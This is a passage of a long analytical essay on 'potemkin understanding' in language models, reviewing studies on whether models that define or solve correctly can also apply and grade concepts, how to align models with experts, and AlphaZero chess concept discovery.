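Physicians must pass exams before they can practise, and developers often test language models on questions from the same exams. An exam covers only a small part of what a physician needs to know, so its value depends on how well a pass indicates knowledge of the rest. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that a pass can be strong evidence of this wider knowledge in a person but much weaker evidence of it in a model.

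### Why a few questions are enough for people

People tend to misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will make the same mistake in every haiku they write. An examiner who knows the usual mistakes can choose a few questions that catch all of them, and anyone who answers those questions correctly almost certainly understands the concept. But a model that can misunderstand the concept in ways people don't may pass the same exam without understanding it.

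To make this precise, let X be the set of all cases and statements relevant to a concept. An interpretation is a function f that marks each item in X as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct one. F_h is the set of interpretations that people can hold. A keystone set S is a group of items from X, with none to spare, such that:

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

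A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation matches f* on every item in a keystone set but differs on some other item. Each item it gets wrong is called a potemkin, after the Potemkin villages, which were facades with no real houses behind them.

Suppose the concept is sepsis, which a patient has when an infection is making their organs fail. One student counts any infection as sepsis. A second counts organ failure from an infection only if there are bacteria in the blood, and a third only if the patient has a fever. The table gives their answers and a model's for six patients, with the wrong answers in bold.

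| Patient | Correct answer | Counts any infection | Requires bacteria in the blood | Requires a fever | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pneumonia, fever, bacteria in the blood, failing kidneys | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** |
| 2. Bladder infection, no fever, no bacteria in the blood, failing kidneys | Yes | Yes | **No** | **No** | Yes |
| 3. Throat infection, fever, healthy organs | No | **Yes** | No | No | No |
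| 4. Heavy bleeding, failing kidneys, no infection | No | No | No | No | No |
| 5. Infected wound, fever, no bacteria in the blood, failing kidneys | Yes | Yes | **No** | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Broken wrist | No | No | No | No | **Yes** |

Patients 2 and 3 form a keystone set. The students who think sepsis requires bacteria or a fever get patient 2 wrong, and the student who counts any infection as sepsis gets patient 3 wrong. The model gets both patients right, so it passes an exam that all three students fail. Yet it gets patients 1 and 6 wrong, missing the clearest case of sepsis and diagnosing sepsis in someone with a broken wrist, so these two patients are potemkins.

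There are 64 patterns of yes-or-no answers for six patients. The people in this example use only four of them, so two questions are enough. If people could use any pattern, 16 of the 64 would have the right answers to both questions, and 15 of those would be wrong about at least one other patient.

Mancoridis and her co-authors state that an exam built for people is valid for models if models can interpret concepts only in the ways that people do. A weaker condition would also be enough: every misreading a model might have leads to a wrong answer on at least one exam question. Even if that condition fails, a model that gets 95 percent on a random sample of exam questions should do about as well on more questions of the same kind. But a hospital wants to know how the model will do on patients, and the exam score alone doesn't show that.

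A keystone set also depends on a complete list of human misreadings, which nobody has for a real medical concept. If some students thought that organ failure from any cause was sepsis, they would be right about patients 2 and 3 and wrong about patient 4, so the two questions would no longer be enough.

### Defining a concept and using it

In their main experiment, the researchers treated a correct definition as the keystone, reasoning that people who can clearly define a haiku know what one is. They chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory (the mathematical study of strategic choices) and 11 psychological biases. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined each concept, and the researchers judged 94.2 percent of the definitions correct. The models then had to use the concepts in three kinds of task.

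| Task | Example | Wrong after a correct definition |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Decide whether two words form a slant rhyme (a near rhyme) | 28% |
| Generation | Invent a game in which one player has a strategy that always beats their other options | 40% |
| Editing | Complete a haiku that has a section missing | 40% |

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but failed to produce rhyming words when it had to use the scheme. When asked, it answered that its lines didn't rhyme. *CORE* (2025) describes a similar pattern in maths, in which GPT-4o failed exercises because of conceptual errors but could usually state the concept correctly afterward.

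Results for individual models and domains differ widely from the averages. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes in generating or editing examples of psychological biases. Each of these results comes from at most 11 responses.

Some of the failures may have had little to do with the concept, because the generation tasks added other requirements, such as using dialogue and including the word "gravity", or making every payoff in a game different. For the biases, the correct classification was the majority opinion of three psychologists on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Whether a post shows "naive cynicism" is easier to dispute than the game theory classifications, which have provable answers. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified about 9 percent of the game theory examples but 41 percent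 of the posts.

The training text may explain part of the gap between defining a concept and using it. Definitions of well-known concepts are common in books and on websites, whereas a haiku that must meet three unusual conditions has to be new. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites a finding that GPT-4 decoded a simple code correctly 51 percent of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13 percent when it was an unlikely one. It also reports that reasoning models do much better on such tasks, though the likelihood of the answer still affects their accuracy.

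### Models that contradict their own examples

A model that misuses a concept might have a single mistaken idea of it or several conflicting ones. To find out which, Mancoridis and her co-authors had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate conversation, they asked each model whether each item it had written was an example.

The models contradicted themselves 11 percent of the time on average, compared with the 50 percent expected from random answers. GPT-4o contradicted itself on 32 percent of its items and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on about 31 percent, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did so on 2 percent or less.

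The researchers conclude that models hold conflicting versions of the same concept. That explanation fits the results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it fits DeepSeek-R1's poorly, because that model hardly ever contradicted itself yet misclassified about 24 percent of the researchers' examples. Either its concepts were wrong but stable, or the examples it wrote for itself were easier to classify.

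In a more general version of the test, a model first had to answer an exam question correctly. It then wrote five related questions, answered them, made a subtly wrong version of each answer and graded both versions. In 31 percent of cases, it marked an original answer wrong or an altered one right. The researchers call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because each such case means the model made a mistake in answering or grading, and its grading can miss other mistakes. But they told the model to accept only answers that were completely correct, including the reasoning, so strict grading could also explain some of the mismatches.

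### What people would score

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply. If so, a correct definition isn't a keystone for people either. Mancoridis and her co-authors partly answer this with a harder keystone that requires both a correct definition and several correct classifications. Models that passed this harder test did only modestly better on ten further examples.

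The most important comparison is still missing, because no person took any of these tests. A potemkin is supposed to be a mistake that someone who passed the keystone questions wouldn't make. If people who can define slant rhyme misjudged 20 percent of word pairs, most of a model's 28 percent error rate would be ordinary human error. The researchers show mistakes that a person who understood the concept would be unlikely to make, but they picked those examples for that purpose. The post's author also doubts that people would fail as often as the models.

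Another criticism in the post is that the researchers inflated their failure rates by doubling them. They doubled only the rates for tasks with two possible answers, so they reported 28 percent for classification as 0.55 and 31 percent for self-grading as 0.62. Doubling is a fair correction for chance, much like the one in Cohen's kappa, because a model that guesses at random then scores 1. But the paper is wrong to describe 0.55 as the share of questions answered incorrectly, and 0.62 is not a lower bound on the share of mistakes. The post, however, understates the rates for generation and editing by halving them too, although the researchers had never doubled them.

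### Newer models and stated definitions

All the models in the 2025 study are now old, and newer ones can be very good at applying a definition they are given. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) used 1,244 items that give a familiar term a new meaning. GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning on 99.8 percent of them and GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0 percent, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so on only 63.0 percent. These items are easier than the 2025 tasks in one respect, since the model doesn't have to recall the definition or notice that it needs one. GPT-5.6 Terra got some contract questions wrong when the contract's own definition of a term was missing, but right when it was included.

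Giving a model the knowledge it needs helps less on questions where that knowledge is harder to apply. *KLEAR* (2026) tested eight models on questions in Korean at several levels of application, including matched questions that required the same knowledge. No model did better at the highest level than at the one below. Even with the necessary knowledge provided, the models scored only 62.7 to 94.3 percent at the highest level, and adding statements about how to apply it raised accuracy by another 2.9 to 15.3 percentage points. This is evidence of a gap between knowing and applying, but not evidence that models differ from people in this respect, since such questions are presumably harder for people too.

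Models can also write good definitions but judge definitions poorly. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found that models could tell when a term appeared in the wrong context, but they had trouble noticing that a definition was incomplete and rejected some correct definitions for made-up reasons. This is another reason not to treat a model's correct definition as proof that it has the concept.

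### Solving a problem and grading a solution

Teachers usually assume that someone who can solve a maths problem can also recognise a bad solution to it. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on nine reasoning models and 195 American adults. The potemkin study lacked this kind of human comparison.

The researchers took maths problems with sound solutions and damaged the reasoning while keeping the correct final answer. They deleted a step, shuffled the steps, removed a necessary fact from the problem, or replaced the solution with a circular argument. Models and people graded these solutions, along with sound solutions and solutions that were wrong throughout, from 0 to 3, where 3 meant no flaws. The researchers counted a grade as correct if it was 3 for a sound solution or lower for a flawed one.

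| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 80.8% | at least 94.7% |
| Grade a sound solution | 83.1% | at least 90.5% |
| Grade a solution with bad reasoning and a wrong answer | 80.3% | at least 97.4% |
| Grade a solution with bad reasoning and a correct answer | 74.5% | 25.2% to 83.4% |

In the last row, o1, a model from 2024, scored lowest and Claude Fable 5 scored highest. GPT-5 scored 51.6 percent. Even the best model was at least 11 points worse at grading these solutions than at solving problems, while the gap for people was about 6 points.

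In one problem, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The flawed solution states that he has 20 trucks because of a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and never derives the number. GPT-6 Astra gave the solution full marks, crediting it with reasoning equivalent to t + 2t = 60, which it didn't contain.

Sun and her co-authors attribute such mistakes to "answer confirmation bias", in which a model often solves the problem itself, gets the same answer, and then overlooks or excuses flaws in the reasoning. To test this, they took four open models and replaced the internal numbers produced by a correct final answer with those produced by a wrong one. The models' verdicts often flipped, which shows that the final answer influences how they judge the reasoning.

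The comparison with people has limits. The adults worked only on problems from the easier of the two main sources, and models did worse on the harder one. The adults were also close to chance at spotting a missing step. Claude Fable 5 graded the flawed solutions more accurately than the adults did, so the newest models are not necessarily worse graders than ordinary adults. Models are unusual in that their skill at solving problems predicts little about how well they grade, so an exam that tests only problem-solving would be a poor way to choose a model to mark students' work.

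### Consistent models can be consistently wrong

If a model's judgments often contradict its earlier output, it seems sensible to prefer more consistent models. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested this idea on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using 491 concepts from general, medical and financial questions. In each test, a model produced something and then judged it. In one, the model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then tried to answer it.

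The tests most similar to the 2025 ones again asked models for examples and non-examples of concepts. On average, the models rejected about 6 percent of their own examples and accepted about 17 percent of their own non-examples. The overall rate of contradiction is still about 11 percent, though this doesn't cleanly measure progress because the concepts and most of the models were different.

The researchers then compared each model's consistency with how often it repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed as errors. More consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for scores on medical exam questions. A 0.1 rise in consistency, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was associated with roughly 12 percent higher odds of repeating a mistake.

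This evidence is weaker than its 440 data points suggest, because the relationship held only between models, and there were just ten. Within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes on that concept. Much of the result also came from one test, in which a model wrote a correct answer with an incomplete reason and then judged it. Still, a model could plausibly be both consistent and wrong, just as a physician who learned an outdated rule will apply it both when treating patients and when reviewing their charts.

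### Good work on the wrong problem

In all these tests, the prompt names the concept or makes the task plain. At work, people often have to notice which concept applies. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) tested this with 223 tasks, most of them based on real professional incidents. In one, a company receives a takeover offer that expires in 48 hours. Models calculated the company's value but didn't consider what they could infer from the buyer's hurry. In another, a firm that pays developers for finding bugs reports that the number of bugs found has risen 316 percent. Models praised the result, although the developer who wrote the code had also found 67 percent of the bugs.

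Each task has five mandatory criteria, which mostly check whether the response avoids a trap that Maloo had predicted. A response that fails any of them scores zero. Otherwise, the score is:

0.40 + 0.35 × share of "good-to-have" criteria met + 0.25 × share of "ideal" criteria met

Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the 16 models, passing all the mandatory criteria on 27.9 percent of tasks. GPT-5.4 came second with 21.1 percent. On the 158 tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 failed, it met about 60 percent of the good-to-have criteria, such as careful use of the data. Its responses often looked professional but missed the main point.

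The low pass rates are partly due to the scoring rule, which requires a model to meet all five mandatory criteria. A model that met each criterion 77.5 percent of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 28 percent of tasks. However, Maloo reported each model's best run out of three, which favours the models. Gemini 3 Flash was the only judge, and no human professionals attempted the tasks.

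This resembles potemkin understanding because the models seem to have knowledge they don't use. Maloo writes that the models can explain the relevant game theory when asked directly, but the paper reports no test of this. The paper also describes the mistakes as ones a senior practitioner would correct in a junior colleague's first draft. If juniors make the same mistakes, the mistakes are human and don't fit the definition of a potemkin. *KWBench* is better evidence that models fail to recognise problems than that they misunderstand concepts in ways people never would.

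Even the failure to recognise problems is uncertain, because Maloo didn't repeat the tasks with hints. A hint would have corrected the response if the model had only failed to recognise the problem, but might not have helped if the model couldn't do the analysis at all.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) reports a test of this kind on three small open models, using short stories about what people know and do. Llama-3.1-8B identified what a character knew or believed 99.4 percent of the time but predicted the character's behaviour correctly only 28.9 percent of the time. With two options, that is worse than guessing, which suggests that the model was ignoring what the character didn't know. A reminder about the character's state of mind raised its prediction accuracy to 63.2 percent. Worked examples raised it to 66.0 percent but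 lowered the model's accuracy at judging the behaviour from 26.2 to 14.0 percent.

Hints therefore recovered part of the missing performance in a small model but left many errors. Rerunning *KWBench* with a hint such as "the buyer may know something you don't" would show how many of the larger models' failures a user could prevent with a better prompt.

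## Bringing models closer to experts and what it gains

Improving the prompt is the easiest way to bring a model closer to experts. A hospital's prompt could list the criteria its physicians use or include charts they have already judged. The hospital could instead train the model on their judgments, which changes the model's weights, the numbers it computes with. Researchers can also adjust a model's internal states so that it treats two cases as similar when people do.

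### A study of nine experts

*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* compares several of these methods on one task, using business proposals that AI systems generated from patents. Nine experts scored the proposals on six criteria, such as technical validity and innovativeness. Three of them were researchers in language technology, and six worked in the IT industry. In a questionnaire, each expert also described their background, explained how they score each criterion, and gave reasons for their scores on some example proposals.

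The researchers then had Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, predict the exact score a given expert had assigned. They tried two kinds of prompt and two ways of changing the model, fine-tuning and model editing. Fine-tuning continues a model's training, in this case on one expert's scores. Model editing alters selected weights, usually to insert a fact such as the name of a new president, but here the researchers used it to insert an expert's way of scoring.

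| Method | Average exact matches | Range across experts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt describing the criterion | 16.1% | 2.3 to 33.8% |
| Same prompt with some of the expert's scored proposals | 27.1% | 10.9 to 43.5% |
| Editing, with the expert's background | 29.4% | 20.3 to 38.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the expert's scores | 33.3% | 21.5 to 45.9% |

Including worked judgments in the prompt raised accuracy for all nine experts and achieved almost two-thirds of the gain from fine-tuning. The 29.4 percent accuracy for editing may be inflated by choosing the best number of edits for each expert, which nobody could know in advance. When the researchers averaged accuracy across the experts after each edit, it never rose above 25.4 percent.

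The model could imitate some experts much better than others. The researchers' explanation is that the model needs only a small adjustment to match an expert who already scores much as it does. Their results don't fit that explanation well. Expert D started at 9.4 percent and reached 45.9 with fine-tuning, while expert E started at 17.5, the third-highest figure, and no method got past 22.8.

Giving the model more information about an expert often lowered its accuracy. Adding the expert's stated criteria to the edits raised accuracy for one expert, left it unchanged for another and lowered it for seven, by up to 13 points. Also adding the expert's reasons for particular scores produced the same split, and the average loss compared with background alone grew from about 3 points to 5.

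### Knowledge that experts can't put into words

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses to judge or act but can't fully put into words. An experienced physician may see from the doorway that a patient is seriously ill and only afterwards point to the grey skin and quick breathing. A list of those signs would leave out how she weighs them, and perhaps other signs she uses without noticing.

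The researchers suggest that the experts' written criteria were incomplete in this way. That would explain why scored examples helped when criteria didn't, since a score reflects everything the expert considered, including what they couldn't name. But the researchers also point out that the experts filled in the questionnaire after scoring the proposals, so they may have described reasons they thought of later.

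The editing method, designed for facts, could also be to blame, because a rule such as "give a high score if the need is real" requires interpretation each time. The researchers tested the criteria only through editing and never put them in the scoring prompt, so the study doesn't show whether telling a model an expert's criteria works.

The gains from scored examples also don't have to involve tacit knowledge. With the plain prompt, the model matched expert C only 2.3 percent of the time, which is worse than random guessing on any ordinary rating scale, so it must have been using a different part of the scale from the expert. A few scored proposals would correct that even if the model learned nothing about what the expert values.

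The results for the six criteria raise the same problem. Averaged over experts and numbers of edits, accuracy was between 33 and 36 percent for technical validity, market size and specificity, but 10 percent for competitive advantage, 6 percent for whether the need was real and 4 percent for innovativeness. The researchers attribute the gap to the outside knowledge and values that the last three criteria require and that a proposal's text doesn't supply. That is plausible for innovativeness, but market size also depends on outside knowledge, as the researchers note when they describe the data. An accuracy of 4 percent again suggests a mismatch in how the scale was used.

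### Experts who change their minds

About three months after first scoring the proposals, the experts rescored some of them. They gave the same score 37.5 percent of the time, a score one point higher 37.5 percent of the time, and a score one point lower 25 percent of the time. The researchers don't report how many scores they compared, but there may have been as few as eight, since all three percentages are multiples of an eighth.

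If the figure holds up, a model that had learned an expert's first scores perfectly would match the second set only 37.5 percent of the time, so by exact matches, fine-tuning's 33.3 percent looks close to the human ceiling. Exact matches ignore the size of the differences, which makes the experts look less consistent than they were and hides how far off the model could be. The experts never changed a score by more than one point, whereas the edited model was off by two or more in 41.6 percent of cases, down from 54.3 percent with the plain prompt.

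### Standards that other experts can apply

Giving a set of criteria to somebody else can show how much of an expert's knowledge the criteria contain. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) did this with standards for judging how AI systems report the news. They work at Forum AI, which builds evaluations based on expert judgment, so they have a commercial interest in showing that expert guidance matters.

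The researchers interviewed senior experts about particular AI answers, because asking only for general principles would have missed the cues the experts used. They used the interviews to write a set of standards, which other experts then applied. The researchers revised the wording wherever persistent disagreement suggested it was unclear. Finally, they adjusted an AI judge until it reproduced the experts' labels as well as they could manage.

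The standards require a judge to sort the sources cited in an answer into six types, such as scholarly or commercial, and to flag state-controlled outlets. Two experts who had not helped write the standards agreed well on source type (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83) and moderately on state control (0.69). The AI judge's F1 scores against the agreed labels were 0.81 for source type and 0.97 for state control.

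The researchers also gave two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, a minimal description of the task and had them devise their own ways of rating sources. The table compares how closely these agents and the expert-guided judge, which also used Claude Code, agreed with the experts.

| Measure | Claude with expert guidance | Claude alone | Codex alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of sources (rank correlation) | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
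| Spotting bad sources (kappa) | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Ranking of whole answers (rank correlation) | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

The design of the comparison favours the guided judge. The researchers defined a bad source largely by the experts' categories, which the guided judge had to use and the other two were not given. They also adjusted the guided judge repeatedly against labelled examples, while the agents working alone had no labels and only one round of revision. The gains could therefore come from the written standards, the labelled examples or the extra work. Goldfarb and colleagues call the comparison preliminary and plan to test the parts separately, but they already conclude in their summary that prompt engineering can't replace expert reasoning.

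Still, written criteria can help when people have refined them on real cases. The grader of maths solutions that Beesetty tested agreed much better with native speakers once it had their instructions. General prompts to think harder are less dependable, because in T-FIX they raised some scores for expert alignment and lowered others.

It also matters that the type of a source is easy to describe. Political neutrality is harder to describe, and the experts settled on a flowchart that classifies the user's request and then applies a different rule to each class. Two experts who followed it agreed with an alpha of 0.72, and the AI judge's F1 score was 0.86. The experts' agreement shows that people can follow the flowchart consistently, but the flowchart may still miss some of what its designers know about neutrality, because a clear rule can produce agreement by leaving out whatever was hard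 to state.

### Training on experts' judgments

Experts can score examples without putting their knowledge into words, and fine-tuning can use more of these examples than fit in a prompt. In the study of business proposals, fine-tuning beat editing by 26 points for expert D and 12 for expert B, but editing did better for five of the nine experts, by at most 5 points.

The gains are hard to interpret because the researchers didn't compare the methods with a model that always gives an expert's most common score. For expert B, fine-tuning and worked examples in the prompt reached the same accuracy, 43.54 percent. That could be a coincidence, or both versions of the model may have learned to give nearly every proposal the same score.

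The choice of examples matters as well as their number. A single edit raised average accuracy by 2.5 to 8 points, depending on which of ten scored proposals the researchers used, and a proposal that helped with one expert could fail to help with another. Each expert had supplied only a small training set. With more data, training can work well even on a small model, as it did in the climate test by Lacombe and colleagues.

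### Reshaping what a model treats as similar

Training on scores changes a model's answers but might not change how the model organises the subject. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) tried to change that organisation directly in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, published in *Nature*. They started from the millions of odd-one-out judgments that 12,340 people made for the THINGS collection. Their method, AligNet, has four steps.

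1. Estimate how people would divide over each set of three pictures. A statistical model does this, because the data contain only individual choices.
2. Adjust a large image model, the "teacher", so that its similarities predict those divisions. The adjustment applies the same linear transformation to the list of numbers for every picture. A penalty keeps the transformation simple, so that pictures that were close neighbours tend to stay close.
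3. Have the teacher judge 10 million new sets of three, drawn from over a million photographs. The researchers first sort the photographs into 500 clusters, then take two pictures from one cluster and one from another.
4. Train other models, the "students", to reproduce the teacher's probabilities.

In the first two steps, the similarity S of each pair determines how likely the model is to keep that pair together:

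P(keep a and b together) = e^S(a,b) / (sum of e^S over all three pairs)

Suppose the similarity is 2 for a dog and a cat, and 0 for either animal and a car. The model picks the car as the odd one out with probability e² / (e² + 1 + 1) = 0.79. If 60 percent of people pick the car and the rest split evenly between the dog and the cat, training should lower the similarity between the dog and the cat to about 1.1. The model therefore learns how divided people are as well as which answer is most popular.

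The researchers tested the students on new human judgments at three levels of detail. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Pictures | Before | After | People with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| From broadly different categories | 36 to 57% | 66 to 69% | 62% |
| From within one category | 46 to 63% | 59 to 63% | 66% |
| Two from one class, one from another | 70 to 94% | up to 93% | 89% |

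The largest gains were on broad categories, where the weakest model had been close to guessing. Before the training, one model placed lizards near some plants and fruits with similar colours or textures, but afterwards it placed them near other animals. The students could beat the human figure because the researchers scored them against the majority choice.

The aligned models' uncertainty also became more like people's. On broad categories, its correlation with the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) later compared nine of the aligned models with their originals and also found that the aligned versions predicted people's choices better (58 percent against 48). They also better predicted activity in a part of the brain that recognises objects.

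None of this involved expert knowledge. Doing the same for skin lesions would require similarity judgments from dermatologists, who couldn't supply millions of them. The teacher model is a promising way to get more out of a small set of judgments, but every student model would also learn its mistakes.

Experts may need more than one set of similarities. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) used judgments that people made with another picture in view. Given a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart, a model with fixed similarities grouped the canoe with the cart. People who had a deer in view grouped the dog with the cart, presumably because of the horse. Letting the similarities depend on context raised accuracy by up to 15 percent, and it helped both the original models and the AligNet ones. (Some of the researchers had also worked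 on AligNet.) Physicians likewise regroup cases to suit the decision. They group sepsis with a bladder infection when choosing an antibiotic, and with heavy bleeding when deciding who needs intensive care.

### Why moderate alignment might be worst

Closer agreement with people doesn't automatically make a model better at its task. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) reports that among models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the more accurate classifiers matched human similarity judgments no better than the less accurate ones. Among models trained on images and text, the more accurate ones matched those judgments less well.

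In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) argue that a model should learn well from a few examples if its alignment with people is either very high or very low, and badly if it is in between.

They treat learning as a conversation over a noisy line. A physician describes a new disease to a student by answering questions such as "Is it more like sepsis or more like dehydration?" If the two judge similarity the same way, the student can use every answer. If they disagree at random about half of all comparisons, the student learns nothing from the answers. If they disagree about every comparison, a student who knows this can reverse the answers and use them all.

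Let ε be the share of comparisons on which the two disagree. The useful information in each answer, in bits, is

C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂ (1 − ε)

and the student needs at least 1/C times as many answers as a perfectly aligned student would.

| Disagreement (ε) | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 times as many |
| 10% | 1.9 times |
| 30% | 8.4 times |
| 50% | no number is enough |
| 90% | 1.9 times |
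| 100% | 1 times |

To test the prediction, Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 image models with over 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. The five models that agreed most with people learned new categories best from a few examples, and the five that agreed least did better than five in the middle. The three groups ranked in the same order on unusual pictures.

| Accuracy on | Most aligned | Middle | Least aligned |
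|---|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs that mislead most models | 60% | 10% | 31% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 62% | 39% | 51% |
| Sketches | 48% | 27% | 38% |

Across all 491 models, how far a model's alignment was from the average accounted for about 20 percent of the variation in how well the models learned from one example per category. The link remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy on ordinary photographs. It was weaker for pictures of clothes and weakest for handwritten digits, which look least like the pictures people had judged.

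The data fit a U shape but support the theory less strongly. In the theory, the low point is at 50 percent disagreement, but the test measured each model's distance from the average model. The two coincide only if the average model agrees with people no more often than chance. To be past the theory's low point, a model would have to get most comparisons backwards, and the learning method would have to make use of that.

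A simpler explanation for the good results at low alignment may be that some good models organise pictures differently from people. Models of the same design tended to cluster together, and all the models in the BEiT family combined very low alignment with strong learning from few examples. A developer who raises a model's alignment from low to moderate still can't count on any improvement.

### Gains on one task and losses on another

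Comparing a model with an adjusted version of itself is a better test than comparing hundreds of different models, because most other things stay the same. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) made this comparison and found that adjusting a model only to fit human judgments could make it worse at later tasks, such as learning from a few examples and detecting anomalies. When the researchers also preserved each picture's nearest neighbours, the model matched human judgments more closely than before and often did better on those tasks, though not consistently on ImageNet. The damage probably occurs because human judgments about everyday objects mostly concern broad categories, so fitting a model to them can erase fine distinctions it had already learned, such as those between breeds of dog.

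AligNet's penalty serves a similar purpose, and Muttenthaler and colleagues report hardly any trade-off. With one labelled example per category, alignment improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, and one model became 2.7 times as accurate at recognising breeds of pets. All the models also did better on photographs chosen to mislead them, by up to 9.5 percentage points. But alignment did not improve accuracy in the other 8 combinations, so a developer would have to check whether it helps on their own task.

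Improving a model's performance can also reduce its alignment with people. According to *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025), increasing model size, training for longer and other changes that usually make image models more accurate consistently made them match human perception less closely. The study used people's ratings of distorted pictures, and these ratings depend more on blur and noise than on what the pictures show. So it doesn't contradict the AligNet results, which concern the kinds of objects that people group together.

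Matching human knowledge more closely may have benefits besides accuracy, such as making a model easier to understand. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could understand the features that six image models rely on. Participants saw pictures that strongly activated a feature, then either clicked where it would appear in a new picture or described it in words. Features were easier to understand in models whose broad categories matched people's, but agreement on fine perceptual detail made no such difference. With six models, the result is only suggestive. The study also found that a model's performance on other tasks didn't predict how understandable it was.

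Alignment may matter most when a model teaches people. In *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Machine Teaching* (2024), 480 people learned to classify items from machine teachers, and they generally did better with teachers whose measure of similarity was closer to their own. A teacher that made no errors but had an alignment of 0.3 was about as effective as one with an error rate of 40 percent and an alignment of 0.8. The researchers varied the error rate in their analysis after the experiment, so this equivalence is partly calculated. The pattern also did not hold for some arrangements of the classes, where participants used their own strategies.

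All these benefits depend on the task being one that people can do well. Sucholutsky and Griffiths give protein folding as an example of a task where human ideas of similarity don't help and a model should instead match the physical laws involved.

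## When the model knows something the experts do not

Protein folding is an extreme case, but a model can also surpass experts at a task that people do well. Agreement with the experts is then no longer the right target. Suppose a panel of physicians labels 100 charts, and later tests show that 90 of the labels are right. An early model gets 70 right and a newer one gets 95.

| | Early model | Newer model |
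|---|---|---|
| Errors shared with the panel | 6 | 2 |
| Disagreements in which the panel is right | 24 | 3 |
| Disagreements in which the model is right | 4 | 8 |

When the early model disagrees with the panel, the panel is right 86 percent of the time, so training the model to agree would improve it. When the newer model disagrees, the panel is right only 27 percent of the time, so training that model to agree on every chart would correct 3 errors and introduce 8. As with the faults in expert classifications, the mismatch alone doesn't show which side should change. The table can separate the 8 from the 3 only because later tests showed which answers were correct.

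Sometimes a later test settles the matter. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Neptune, which is too faint to see with the naked eye. Astronomers inferred its existence from irregularities in Uranus's orbit, and in 1846 Johann Galle found it with a telescope, about one degree from the calculated position. In chess, too, it is fairly easy to tell who knows more, because the better player wins. That makes chess a good place to look for knowledge that a model has and experts lack.

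### Extracting chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became stronger than any human player. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked in the network for concepts that people don't have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

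The network turns each chess position into a list of thousands of numbers. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a direction in the space of these lists, given by one weight for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position.

To find such directions, the researchers used AlphaZero's search. From a given position, the search produces a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it considers worse. If the preferred line pursues some idea, the score for that idea should be higher along it than along a worse line. A program therefore looks for the weights v that

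minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's list of numbers after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is the list after t moves of the worse line. Keeping the total weight small sets most weights to zero, so that the concept includes nothing irrelevant. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality.

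Suppose the lists had only three numbers.

| Step | Preferred line | Worse line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1, 2) | (1, 1, 3) | (2, 0, −1) |
| 2 | (4, 1, 2) | (2, 2, 2) | (2, −1, 0) |

The weights (0.5, 0, 0) make the preferred line score 1 point higher at both steps, and no smaller total weight can do that. The concept is then whatever the first number tracks. (Taken literally, the formula would also accept weights of zero, so the example requires a difference of at least 1.)

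Nobody has to name the concept in advance. An ordinary probe, by contrast, can find only what its training labels describe, so it can't discover a concept people have never had.

### Filtering for what is teachable and new

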